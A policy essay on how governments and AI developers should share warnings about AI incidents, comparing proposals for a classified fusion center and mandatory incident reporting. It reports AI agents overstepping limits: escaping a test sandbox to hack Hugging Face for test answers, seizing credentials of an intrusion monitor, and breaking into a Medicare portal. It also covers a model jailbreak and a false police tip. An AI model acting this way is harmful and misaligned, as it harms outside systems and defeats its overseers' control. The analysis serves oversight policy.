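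An office that Congress created because of September 11 now leads the federal government's work on AI. But the office has shrunk, and the 2004 act gives Clayton little authority for this role. His powers over budgets, staff and tasks cover the intelligence agencies, but not CAISI, the Treasury's clearinghouse or any AI company. On AI he depends on the president's support, much as Dennis Blair did in his dispute with the CIA over station chiefs.

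Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. The charter gives the task force 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. The task force also decided to commission a separate report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". The last two subjects go beyond the cyber threats that most of the existing channels cover. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, wrote that the task force is focusing on what current law allows.

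Michael is responsible for most of the task force's work on warning. He is building a system through which developers would tell the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Alongside this plan, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". On October 17, after reports that Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications during testing, Clayton said in an interview that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (summarized in MeriTalk, 2026).

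By November 12 the emphasis had shifted to incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report, says task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. An unnamed official said the standards agencies use to decide whether to act against a company might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. At the same meeting, Michael described his work with developers on protocols for reporting incidents.

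Penalties for concealment and relief for reporting can work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would face $10 million in penalties for a known incident, and that an unreported incident has a 20 percent chance of coming out. A developer that thinks only about money will report the incident only if the extra penalty for concealment is above $40 million, since 0.2 × (10 + 40) = 10. If the government cuts the penalty for reported incidents to $2.5 million, an extra penalty of just over $2.5 million is enough, since 0.2 × (10 + 2.5) = 2.5. But if it makes the same cut for all incidents, reported or not, the extra penalty has to be above $10 million. The extra penalty can therefore be much smaller when companies have to report to get relief.

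The relief also has limits. Agencies can decide not to act against a company, but only Congress can stop customers from suing it, as it did for companies that share cyber threat indicators under the 2015 law. A 12-month promise also gives a company little protection from an investigation that begins in the thirteenth month, unless the agencies make clear that incidents reported during the year stay protected. The FTC took a step toward legal action against AI companies over product safety within days of the accord, and its chairman helps lead the task force, so companies have some reason to want the terms in writing.

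On December 3 officials met six companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by December 31 each company would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it would keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each would have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

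These controls could make a company more likely to notice problems, and a problem is harder to hide once an auditor or a director has seen it. But none of the dates is a deadline for reporting an incident to the government, so a company could meet them all and still decide for itself whether to report one.

### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman has made the most detailed proposal for a body that would receive such warnings and send others back. She is a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, and a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman 2026) calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which cleared staff from government and the frontier developers would exchange classified information. Hersman compares how the government and Anthropic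 handled the suspension of Mythos 5 in June to a "pickup game", because they had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went.

Hersman wants the center to focus first on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, starting with biology. Biological attacks are very rare, and defenders have no channel for exchanging information about them comparable to those for cyber attacks, which are common enough that defenders have had plenty of practice. Much of what the government knows about who wants such weapons, and how they are trying to get them, is highly classified. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. She acknowledges that making a weapon takes more than the knowledge it measured, but thinks the trend leaves little time to prepare.

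The exchange would benefit both sides. A developer deciding which biology questions its model should refuse has to guess what a real weapons program would ask. Intelligence analysts may know, but they can't see who is asking the model. Under Hersman's plan, companies would send the center patterns of suspicious behavior, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. The government would send threat intelligence that companies could use to design safeguards. The center's staff would combine the two, run classified tests of models and pass on warnings in a crisis.

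She recognizes that most of a developer's staff could never take part, because clearances are slow to obtain and limited to American citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. She proposes a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for others when necessary. The center would also use "tear lines", less sensitive versions added to secret reports for people with lower clearances. It might then tell a developer's engineers to look out for a certain combination of questions without revealing the source. The 9/11 Commission recommended much the same method, which carries the same risk that the shortened version would contain too little to be useful.

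Hersman points out that export controls restrict who may receive technical information about weapons, and a company that sends a finding to the wrong person may face civil or criminal penalties. Saying nothing is therefore safer for the company, as it was for intelligence officers before 2001. Competitors that pool information also risk breaking antitrust law. A center with a clear legal mandate could determine who may receive which information, and could combine the companies' anonymized data itself so that they did not have to exchange it directly. She would also protect companies from liability when they report in good faith, though she thinks relief from export controls may need an act of Congress.

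She uses the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) as a model for the center's legal structure. The NCTC operates under written rules on information about Americans and brings together staff from the NSA and the CIA. Her center would not collect intelligence abroad or enforce laws. Companies would help govern it, which none do at the NCTC. Companies and the government would share its costs and lend it staff.

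Some of these safeguards conflict with the center's purpose. Hersman would keep identifiable user logs out of it. That would protect many private conversations, but it would also make it hard to notice when one person puts half of a dangerous question to one company's model and the other half to a competitor's. Both companies would see something odd, but the center couldn't tell from their reports that it was the same user. To help with this, the companies could, for example, replace account details with codes that match only when the details do, and ask a court or another authority before revealing a name. This would still miss users who open accounts under different identities.

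She would also put firewalls around the center so that officials could not use shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Companies probably would not join without a promise like this. But if the data showed that someone was close to releasing a pathogen, the FBI would have to act on it. The rules would need to explicitly allow this and give examples. Otherwise staff might think the ban was stricter than it is, as FBI agents did with the wall.

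It is uncertain how much companies would gain from classified information. DHS stopped giving classified cyber indicators to infrastructure companies in 2024 because it thought the results did not justify the cost. Hersman could fairly reply that an electric company can get most of what it needs from public reports of other attacks, while almost nothing comparable is public about biological weapons. Her argument is persuasive for biological weapons but much weaker for cyber threats, where she does not propose to replace what exists.

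Hersman suggested that agencies could create the center as part of the partnerships due by October 3 under the June memorandum. She thought it more important to begin quickly than to begin perfectly, and recommended crisis exercises for officials and company staff. She did not choose a department to run the center, though she listed finding one among the first day's tasks. She also did not specify who would have to act on the center's warnings, a question the CIA and the NCTC had left unanswered before the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009.

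### Other proposals

Several research groups have made related recommendations, though they differ on where information is most lacking. Hersman summarizes three of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that the government designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". An existing office could take on that role sooner than officials could build a new center, but it might not have the secure rooms and cleared staff that Hersman considers essential. The institute also proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts the government would vet in advance and call up when needed.

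The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that the government should give intelligence to frontier developers because it knows things they don't. The usual complaint is the reverse, that companies withhold information from the government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends that the government exchange more information with the AI industry. Both recommendations are compatible with Hersman's center, but agencies could also carry them out through regular briefings, without a new institution.

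The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national center for the reliability and security of advanced AI. It would resemble an enlarged AI institute more than an intelligence fusion center. It could discover that a model was dangerous, but would need help from intelligence agencies to find out whether anyone was trying to exploit the model.

In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made an earlier proposal that was narrower than any of these. It was for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities", based on the way security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who found that a model had a dangerous ability would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the report to agencies that could prepare defenses, such as health agencies if the ability concerned viruses.

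The proposal by O'Brien and his colleagues is about what a model can do, while Hersman's is mostly about who is trying to misuse it. A report about a model's abilities is easier to share because it contains little personal information and often no secret intelligence. It also comes earlier, since the ability exists before anyone has used it. But defenders can't tell from such a report whether an attack is likely, and they can't prepare for everything a model might do. When O'Brien and his colleagues wrote, an order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, so the proposals of 2026 start from voluntary cooperation.

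### A civilian institute or an intelligence agency?

The government has so far leaned toward the intelligence agencies as the place for a body that receives warnings about AI. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, while the Commerce Department is only consulted. Ropes & Gray called this "a significant institutional choice" because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The DNI chairs the task force, and a Pentagon official is designing its system for reporting incidents.

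Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would give the Commerce Department the central role, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The largest developers would have to report major safety incidents to the department. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Only Commerce could seek a block, by asking a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last rule after what happened to Mythos 5, though that alone does not make it a bad rule.

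The main argument for an intelligence agency is what it already knows. A company's safety team may take a series of questions about an obscure chemical for a student's homework, but an analyst who knows that a hostile government has been trying to buy that chemical will read them differently. Only someone who can see both the questions and the secret intelligence can connect them, and intelligence agencies are reluctant to send their best secrets to a department that rarely handles them. These agencies also have secure networks and cleared staff, which a civilian institute would need years to build. Catching foreign intelligence services that steal models from developers is already part of their job.

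Supporters of a civilian host can point out that most of the evidence is about ordinary people. Users, many of them Americans, tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their marriages. Even if a company passed on only a tiny share of this, people might stop trusting it if they learned it went to the NSA, and foreign customers would have more reason to leave. Companies would then send as little as they could. The FBI's past spying on political figures and DHS's collection of intelligence on journalists in Portland give users reason to distrust those agencies too.

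Many AI warnings will not involve an enemy. If a model gets out of its test environment because an engineer made a mistake, other developers and the owners of the systems it reached need to know. Few of them have security clearances, and some are abroad. A civilian institute can talk to them openly, and CAISI already works with Britain's AI Security Institute. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both breaks into foreign computers and defends American ones. If a new model found a flaw that was useful for spying, part of the agency would want to keep it secret and part would want it fixed.

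A civilian host has its own conflict of interest. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American industry, so its officials may be slow to announce that a leading American product is dangerous. CAISI also has a reason to avoid offending developers, because its existing agreements depend on their cooperation.

An AI office in Commerce could also be too weak to make intelligence agencies cooperate. President Bush put the manager of the Information Sharing Environment under the DNI because of the same worry about that position. But developers would bring the AI office evidence that the agencies wanted and could not easily get elsewhere, an advantage the manager lacked.

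The case for an intelligence agency is strongest when the government wants to share secrets with companies, while the case for a civilian institute is strongest when companies are reporting to the government. A civilian institute could receive those reports and house a small group of cleared analysts, who could compare them with intelligence and ask the agencies for more. This would keep most private data out of the intelligence agencies' databases, but it would add a handoff between institutions, and the handling of Mihdhar's visa showed that people who sit together do not always share information. Each report would need one named official responsible for finding out what the other side knew.

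## Which lessons hold when tested on the AI events of 2026

Three events in the summer of 2026 tested warnings about AI in practice. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The American government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two most capable models, which led the company to switch them off for everyone. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, but it is detailed enough to show who knew what on most of the important days.

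### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and looked for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI | An agent in training was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
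| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call responders | The hacking test was causing strange activity on the research network; they advised that it need not stop |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI's incident responders | An intruder had full control of an internal service, which they took offline and rebuilt |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Someone was inside its systems |
| July 16 | The public | An autonomous AI system had attacked Hugging Face; nobody knew whose |
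| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | The hacking test had set off a new alert, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | The public | The agents were OpenAI's |
| August 26 | The public | OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed reports |

By July 6, three groups inside OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. The company writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. It concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

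OpenAI would probably have had five days' warning of the attack if it had put those observations together. The failure resembles the one over Mihdhar's visa, except that a single company had all the facts, and no classification rule or legal wall separated the people who knew them. Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were, and it matters how many other alerts the staff were handling in those weeks. But the responders had already considered the problem serious enough to shut down a service that many researchers used. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. Someone with all three observations might have asked why the agents kept doing this and left the tests off until they had an answer.

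Sharing facts between the two companies would have done less to prevent the attack. Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face then told the police about the break-in. The company also described it publicly in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after that disclosure, on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

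The companies made the connection on July 20 by comparing details. OpenAI had found stolen credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name during its investigation. Comparing details on July 17 would not have stopped the attack, which had ended four days earlier, but OpenAI might have stopped the tests before July 19, when agents took control of more of OpenAI's own systems.

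### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these messages and gives times in Australian Eastern time.

| Date | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Nobody | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into the portal |
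| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team | Its agent had done this in June |
| September 10 | Nobody in the government yet | OpenAI's email was in an inbox for tips from the public |
| September 11 | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | They read the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| September 15 | Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | The weakness was real; the portal went offline |
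| September 17 | The responsible minister's advisers | The agency briefed them |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | The minister's office and others told them |
| September 24 | The public | The prime minister announced it |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI didn't notice the break-in for the first 54 days, then waited another 29 before telling anyone in Australia. The message took the last 9 days to move up through the government.

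Sharing could not have shortened the first period, because nobody had anything to share. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted the company to search billions of past agent runs. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of its records after that attack and told the same hearing that it had found no similar cases in Australia. Publicity about one incident therefore made two companies look for others, which is a good argument for disclosing incidents even after the immediate danger has passed.

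OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon added that his colleagues had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact technical people, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported, and this also explains the choice of inbox.

Services Australia made a similar mistake. Its staff rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable as a measure of damage because the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. But the rating did not reflect the most worrying fact in the email, that an AI model had broken into a government server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks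 Medicare web portal*. Nobody thought to tell the AI Safety Institute until one of the minister's aides texted on September 19 to ask whether the agency had involved it. The aide suggested sending the institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected users because it was so good at finding security flaws. Fable 5, which was for everyone, had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards.

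| Date | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before Fable's launch | Anthropic, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute | Thousands of hours of testing had found no jailbreak that defeated the safeguards generally |
| By June 12 | The US government | Someone had reported a way around Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic | It had to cut off all foreign nationals, for reasons the letter did not specify |
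| Late June | More than 100 American companies and agencies | They could use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The public | The government had relaxed the controls |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The fullest account of the dispute is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but Anthropic was not a neutral party. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak exposed a few minor software flaws that other companies' models could find without one. The government may have had a better reason, such as intelligence about who was using the technique. Unless it publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether the order was an overreaction.

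The government already had the report and had been testing the model with Anthropic for weeks, so pooling more information would not have produced an earlier warning. The two sides had never agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, or who decides. Officials therefore used export controls, which are meant to keep technology away from foreigners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company could comply quickly only by cutting off everyone's access.

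The settlement addressed this gap. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared plan for responding to jailbreaks. Customers got Fable back on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

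| Event | Would pooling known facts have warned anyone earlier? | Where the main gap lay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably, but inside OpenAI, by July 6 | Analysis and escalation within the company |
| Medicare | Not before August; after that, by up to 29 days | Detection, then disclosure |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No, the government already had the report | An agreed response |

### The lessons one by one

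**Incentives to withhold.** The 9/11 Commission's argument that officials risked more by sharing information than by withholding it applies to AI mainly when nobody outside the company can see what happened. Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack, and OpenAI named itself the next day. In the Medicare case no one was asking, and OpenAI took 29 days to come forward. Two cases can't prove that incentives caused the difference, particularly since the first was far more serious and OpenAI was sorting through many incidents by August. But waiting did the company no harm at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. CNA reported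 in November that AI companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

A duty to report would not make the reports candid. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a good report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. Anthropic itself told the government about its agents' visa applications. Jay Clayton then cited the applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He may well be right about responsibility, but other companies will have noticed how the government treated Anthropic after it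 came forward.

**Pooled information still needs analysis.** Before the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009, analysts had access to the relevant reports but did not connect them. OpenAI faced the same problem on a much larger scale. It had a record of the Medicare break-in for almost eight weeks before anyone looked at it. By October it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialized processors and spending more than $500,000 a day.

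This lesson would apply fully to a government center that collected raw logs from developers. The center would have few staff, little knowledge of how each company's systems normally behave, and the same many false alarms that searching for a very rare threat always produces. The lesson would apply less if developers searched their own logs first and reported what they found. The government would then depend on how thoroughly each company searched, so it would need a way to check, such as planting known examples in a company's logs and counting how many its monitoring catches.

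In October the Super Intelligence Force called reporting AI incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the account of this statement did not specify how officials would monitor compliance or what would happen to companies that didn't comply. The program manager of the Information Sharing Environment was in much the same position after 2004, coordinating without authority. A weak coordinator can still work well with companies that want to report, but may get nothing from one that has something to hide.

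The June order complicates this lesson. The Commerce Department had ample authority over Anthropic, and its use of that authority led to a shutdown that affected hundreds of millions of people over what may have been a minor flaw. Officials could ask Anthropic to act voluntarily or shut off its best products, but they had few options in between. Bove mentions a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive had resisted. A coordinator would be more useful with smaller powers, such as ordering a developer to preserve its records or to pause one kind of test for a few days.

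DHS mistook the number of reports from its fusion centers for success. There have been too few AI reports for anyone to make the same mistake, but that could change quickly. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. This may mean that the agents misbehaved often, that the company searched thoroughly, or both, since a developer that hardly looked would have found fewer organizations to inform.

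What each report changed is a more informative measure. By that measure, OpenAI's email succeeded despite everything else that went wrong, because it led Services Australia to take its portal offline five days later. The July 5 alert also changed a decision, as OpenAI shut down the service its agents had taken over, but the tests were running again two days later. The responders had dealt with the software vulnerability but had not addressed the agents' behavior. Using this measure therefore also requires checking whether the decision removed the danger, which takes someone who understands the case.

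**Review can delay warnings.** OpenAI wanted to verify the facts before telling Australia, and Services Australia then spent several days verifying them again before telling the intelligence agency that could help. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and in October it told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours.

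Faster review helps only after someone has noticed the problem. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July; the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay the police complained about came before the company detected the tip.

The false alarm over the Illinois water pump is a reason for caution about quick, unverified warnings. The harm that would come from acting on a false one matters most. The owner of an old statistics website can check its records, or take the site offline for a day, without much harm. Withdrawing a model that companies and hospitals rely on would do far more harm. The first notice should therefore go out early and state clearly what is uncertain, but drastic action should normally wait until someone has tested the claim. An exception is necessary when people might die because of the delay,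 and there will be disagreement about when that is.

Erik Dahl's argument that broad warnings rarely prevent attacks fits the events of this summer well. On June 22 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses were close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*. The attack on Hugging Face came 19 days later. The agencies were right, but they advised leaders to invest in security and fix old software, and nobody had to take a specific step by a set date. They were also thinking mainly of hostile hackers, whereas the attack came from an American company's own test.

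Five days after that statement, OpenAI's on-call staff had a much more specific warning and advised letting the test continue. The company has since promised to define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate and who can decide to pause or end a test. Such a rule belongs with the developer, because whoever first hears of a danger from AI can often fix only part of it. Services Australia could close its portal but had no control over the agent. Hugging Face could remove the agents but could not stop them from trying elsewhere. Only OpenAI could do that, so when an outside body receives a warning about a developer's agents, the warning has to reach someone at the developer with the power to stop them.

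### Where AI differs from terrorism

American terrorism tips can come from thousands of police agencies, but a few companies hold most of the evidence about the most capable AI models. Because an official could call all of them in a morning, a reporting system would be much easier to set up. It would also be more fragile. Another police department may stop a suspect whom the first one ignored, but if a developer ignores what its agents are doing on its own network, there may be no other witness. Anonymity is also harder to provide with so few companies. A center that serves a thousand banks can hide which one was attacked, while competitors could often guess which of half a dozen AI developers had reported a new kind of failure.

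Victims and independent researchers are more important than their small number of reports suggests. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own, and comparing credentials was enough to identify the source. If victims and developers report to the same office, someone there can make that comparison without waiting for the two companies to contact each other.

Investigators can also test a model repeatedly, which they can't do with a terrorist. When someone claims to have found a jailbreak, a laboratory can try it the same day, change the wording, and see whether a competitor's model gives the same answer. Anthropic says it did much of this in June. If both sides had agreed beforehand to run such a comparison together, they might have settled within days whether Fable was unusually dangerous.

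Testing is much less reliable for rare behavior. Suppose an agent breaks into someone else's computer once in a million runs (an invented figure). A laboratory that tests it 10,000 times has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a break-in, while a developer that runs it a billion times would have about 1,000. That scale is realistic, since OpenAI's search for past incidents covered billions of runs. A clean test before release is therefore weak evidence about such behavior, and the developer's records of actual use are much stronger evidence. Tests can also be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during one.

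Unlike a police officer who reports a suspicious van, a developer that reports its own agent is describing its own failure, and it controls most of the evidence. But the developer also has a far better record of the agent's actions than any counterterrorism investigator has of a suspect's, often including the agent's written reasoning, and it can stop the agent at once. The record is only useful if the agent can't tamper with it. On July 19, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to a tool that monitored the company's network for intruders, so records of an agent's behavior need to be kept where the agent can't reach them.

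Finally, an AI warning can spread the harm it describes. A watchlist entry can disrupt someone's travel, but it doesn't show anyone how to build a bomb, whereas a full account of how to get past a model's safeguards may let the next reader do the same. Secrecy about software flaws can usually be short. OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about a weakness on July 6 and published much of the technical story in August. Biology is harder because a developer can repair a model that has explained how to make a virus more contagious, but can't recall the explanation. A report could still describe what kind of help the model gave and how an expert rated it, without including the answer itself. That is enough for most recipients to decide whether to take precautions.

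### A classified channel or better reporting?

To address these problems, Hersman wants the government and developers to exchange secrets through an AI Threat Fusion Center. In September, Zaheed Kara's GovAI paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argued instead for better incident reports and independent investigations.

Kara first argues that reporting laws already existed in July and achieved little. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under the state's 2025 law, a developer generally has to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a developer's agents could break into another company's production systems without the developer having to tell the state. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but European rules do not require an outside investigation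 or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

His brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, in testing or in internal use only. This would have covered the signals of May 26, June 27 and July 5, which all came from models no customer was using. If OpenAI had had to report the June 27 activity within, say, 72 hours, an official would have heard about it eleven days before the attack. That assumes the on-call staff would have recognized it as reportable, but they did not think it serious enough to stop the test. The rule would have to name something staff could observe, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, and require a report regardless of how serious they thought it was.

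Part of this now exists in voluntary form. On October 16 NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published practices for handling incidents while companies train and test agents. According to Hoefer, the practices cover any significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaks through its operator's limits, even if it affects nobody outside the company. They also cover near misses and ask developers to preserve evidence. They don't cover cases where an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving, so the jailbreak behind the June order would need a different channel.

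Kara also wants agents to be easier to trace to their owners. This would have helped Hugging Face, which didn't know whom to contact for a week. He would pilot legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, specify which records they must keep, and require them to plan repairs, which someone would then check.

His case for independent investigation is strong. Three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the July attack, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers June 26 to July 13. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Neither period includes May, when a team at the company first saw an agent misbehaving in this way. Why that observation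 led nowhere is probably the most embarrassing question for OpenAI, and the public has only the company's own answer.

However, METR, the research group that employs two of the three investigators, acknowledges that finding the root cause of an agent's misbehavior could take weeks or months. It suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. More reports would also bring more false alarms, and an agency that received reports of every near miss from every developer could end up with a backlog like the one at DHS.

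Hersman's classified channel would have done little in the first two events. The important facts were not secret, and the people who needed them were engineers at OpenAI, a private company and an Australian agency. Her proposal, published on July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, addressed people misusing models rather than agents acting on their own. Her argument fits the June order better because a standing channel would have given officials a secure place to show Anthropic their evidence. But the channel would have helped only if secrecy was why they didn't show it, and the two sides had already worked together for weeks on testing the model.

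Hersman's argument is strongest for biological weapons, which none of the three events involved. Kara's approach depends on learning from accidents and near misses, so it is a poor way to prepare for a first attack that might kill thousands of people. Some signs of such an attack, such as questions put to an AI model, would also look harmless without secret intelligence about the person asking them. On the public evidence of 2026, better reporting and independent investigation would have helped more often than a classified channel. That evidence can't show how much such a channel would be worth in the case Hersman most fears.

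The government could use both a civilian office and a classified center. Developers would send ordinary incident reports to the office and pass details about weapons or hostile governments through the center. Hersman and Kara both want to protect companies that come forward early, and both of their proposals require everyone to agree in advance on what counts as a serious incident.

Hersman's and Kara's proposals could conflict over what happens to information after a company reports it. Hersman would keep what companies tell her center away from regulators who might punish them, while Kara wants outsiders to investigate serious incidents and someone to check that the developer has fixed the cause. A company might then report an embarrassing failure to the classified center and treat the matter as closed. To prevent this, the law could say that telling the center about an incident never replaces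 the duty to report it to the civilian office, even if the civilian report must omit dangerous details.
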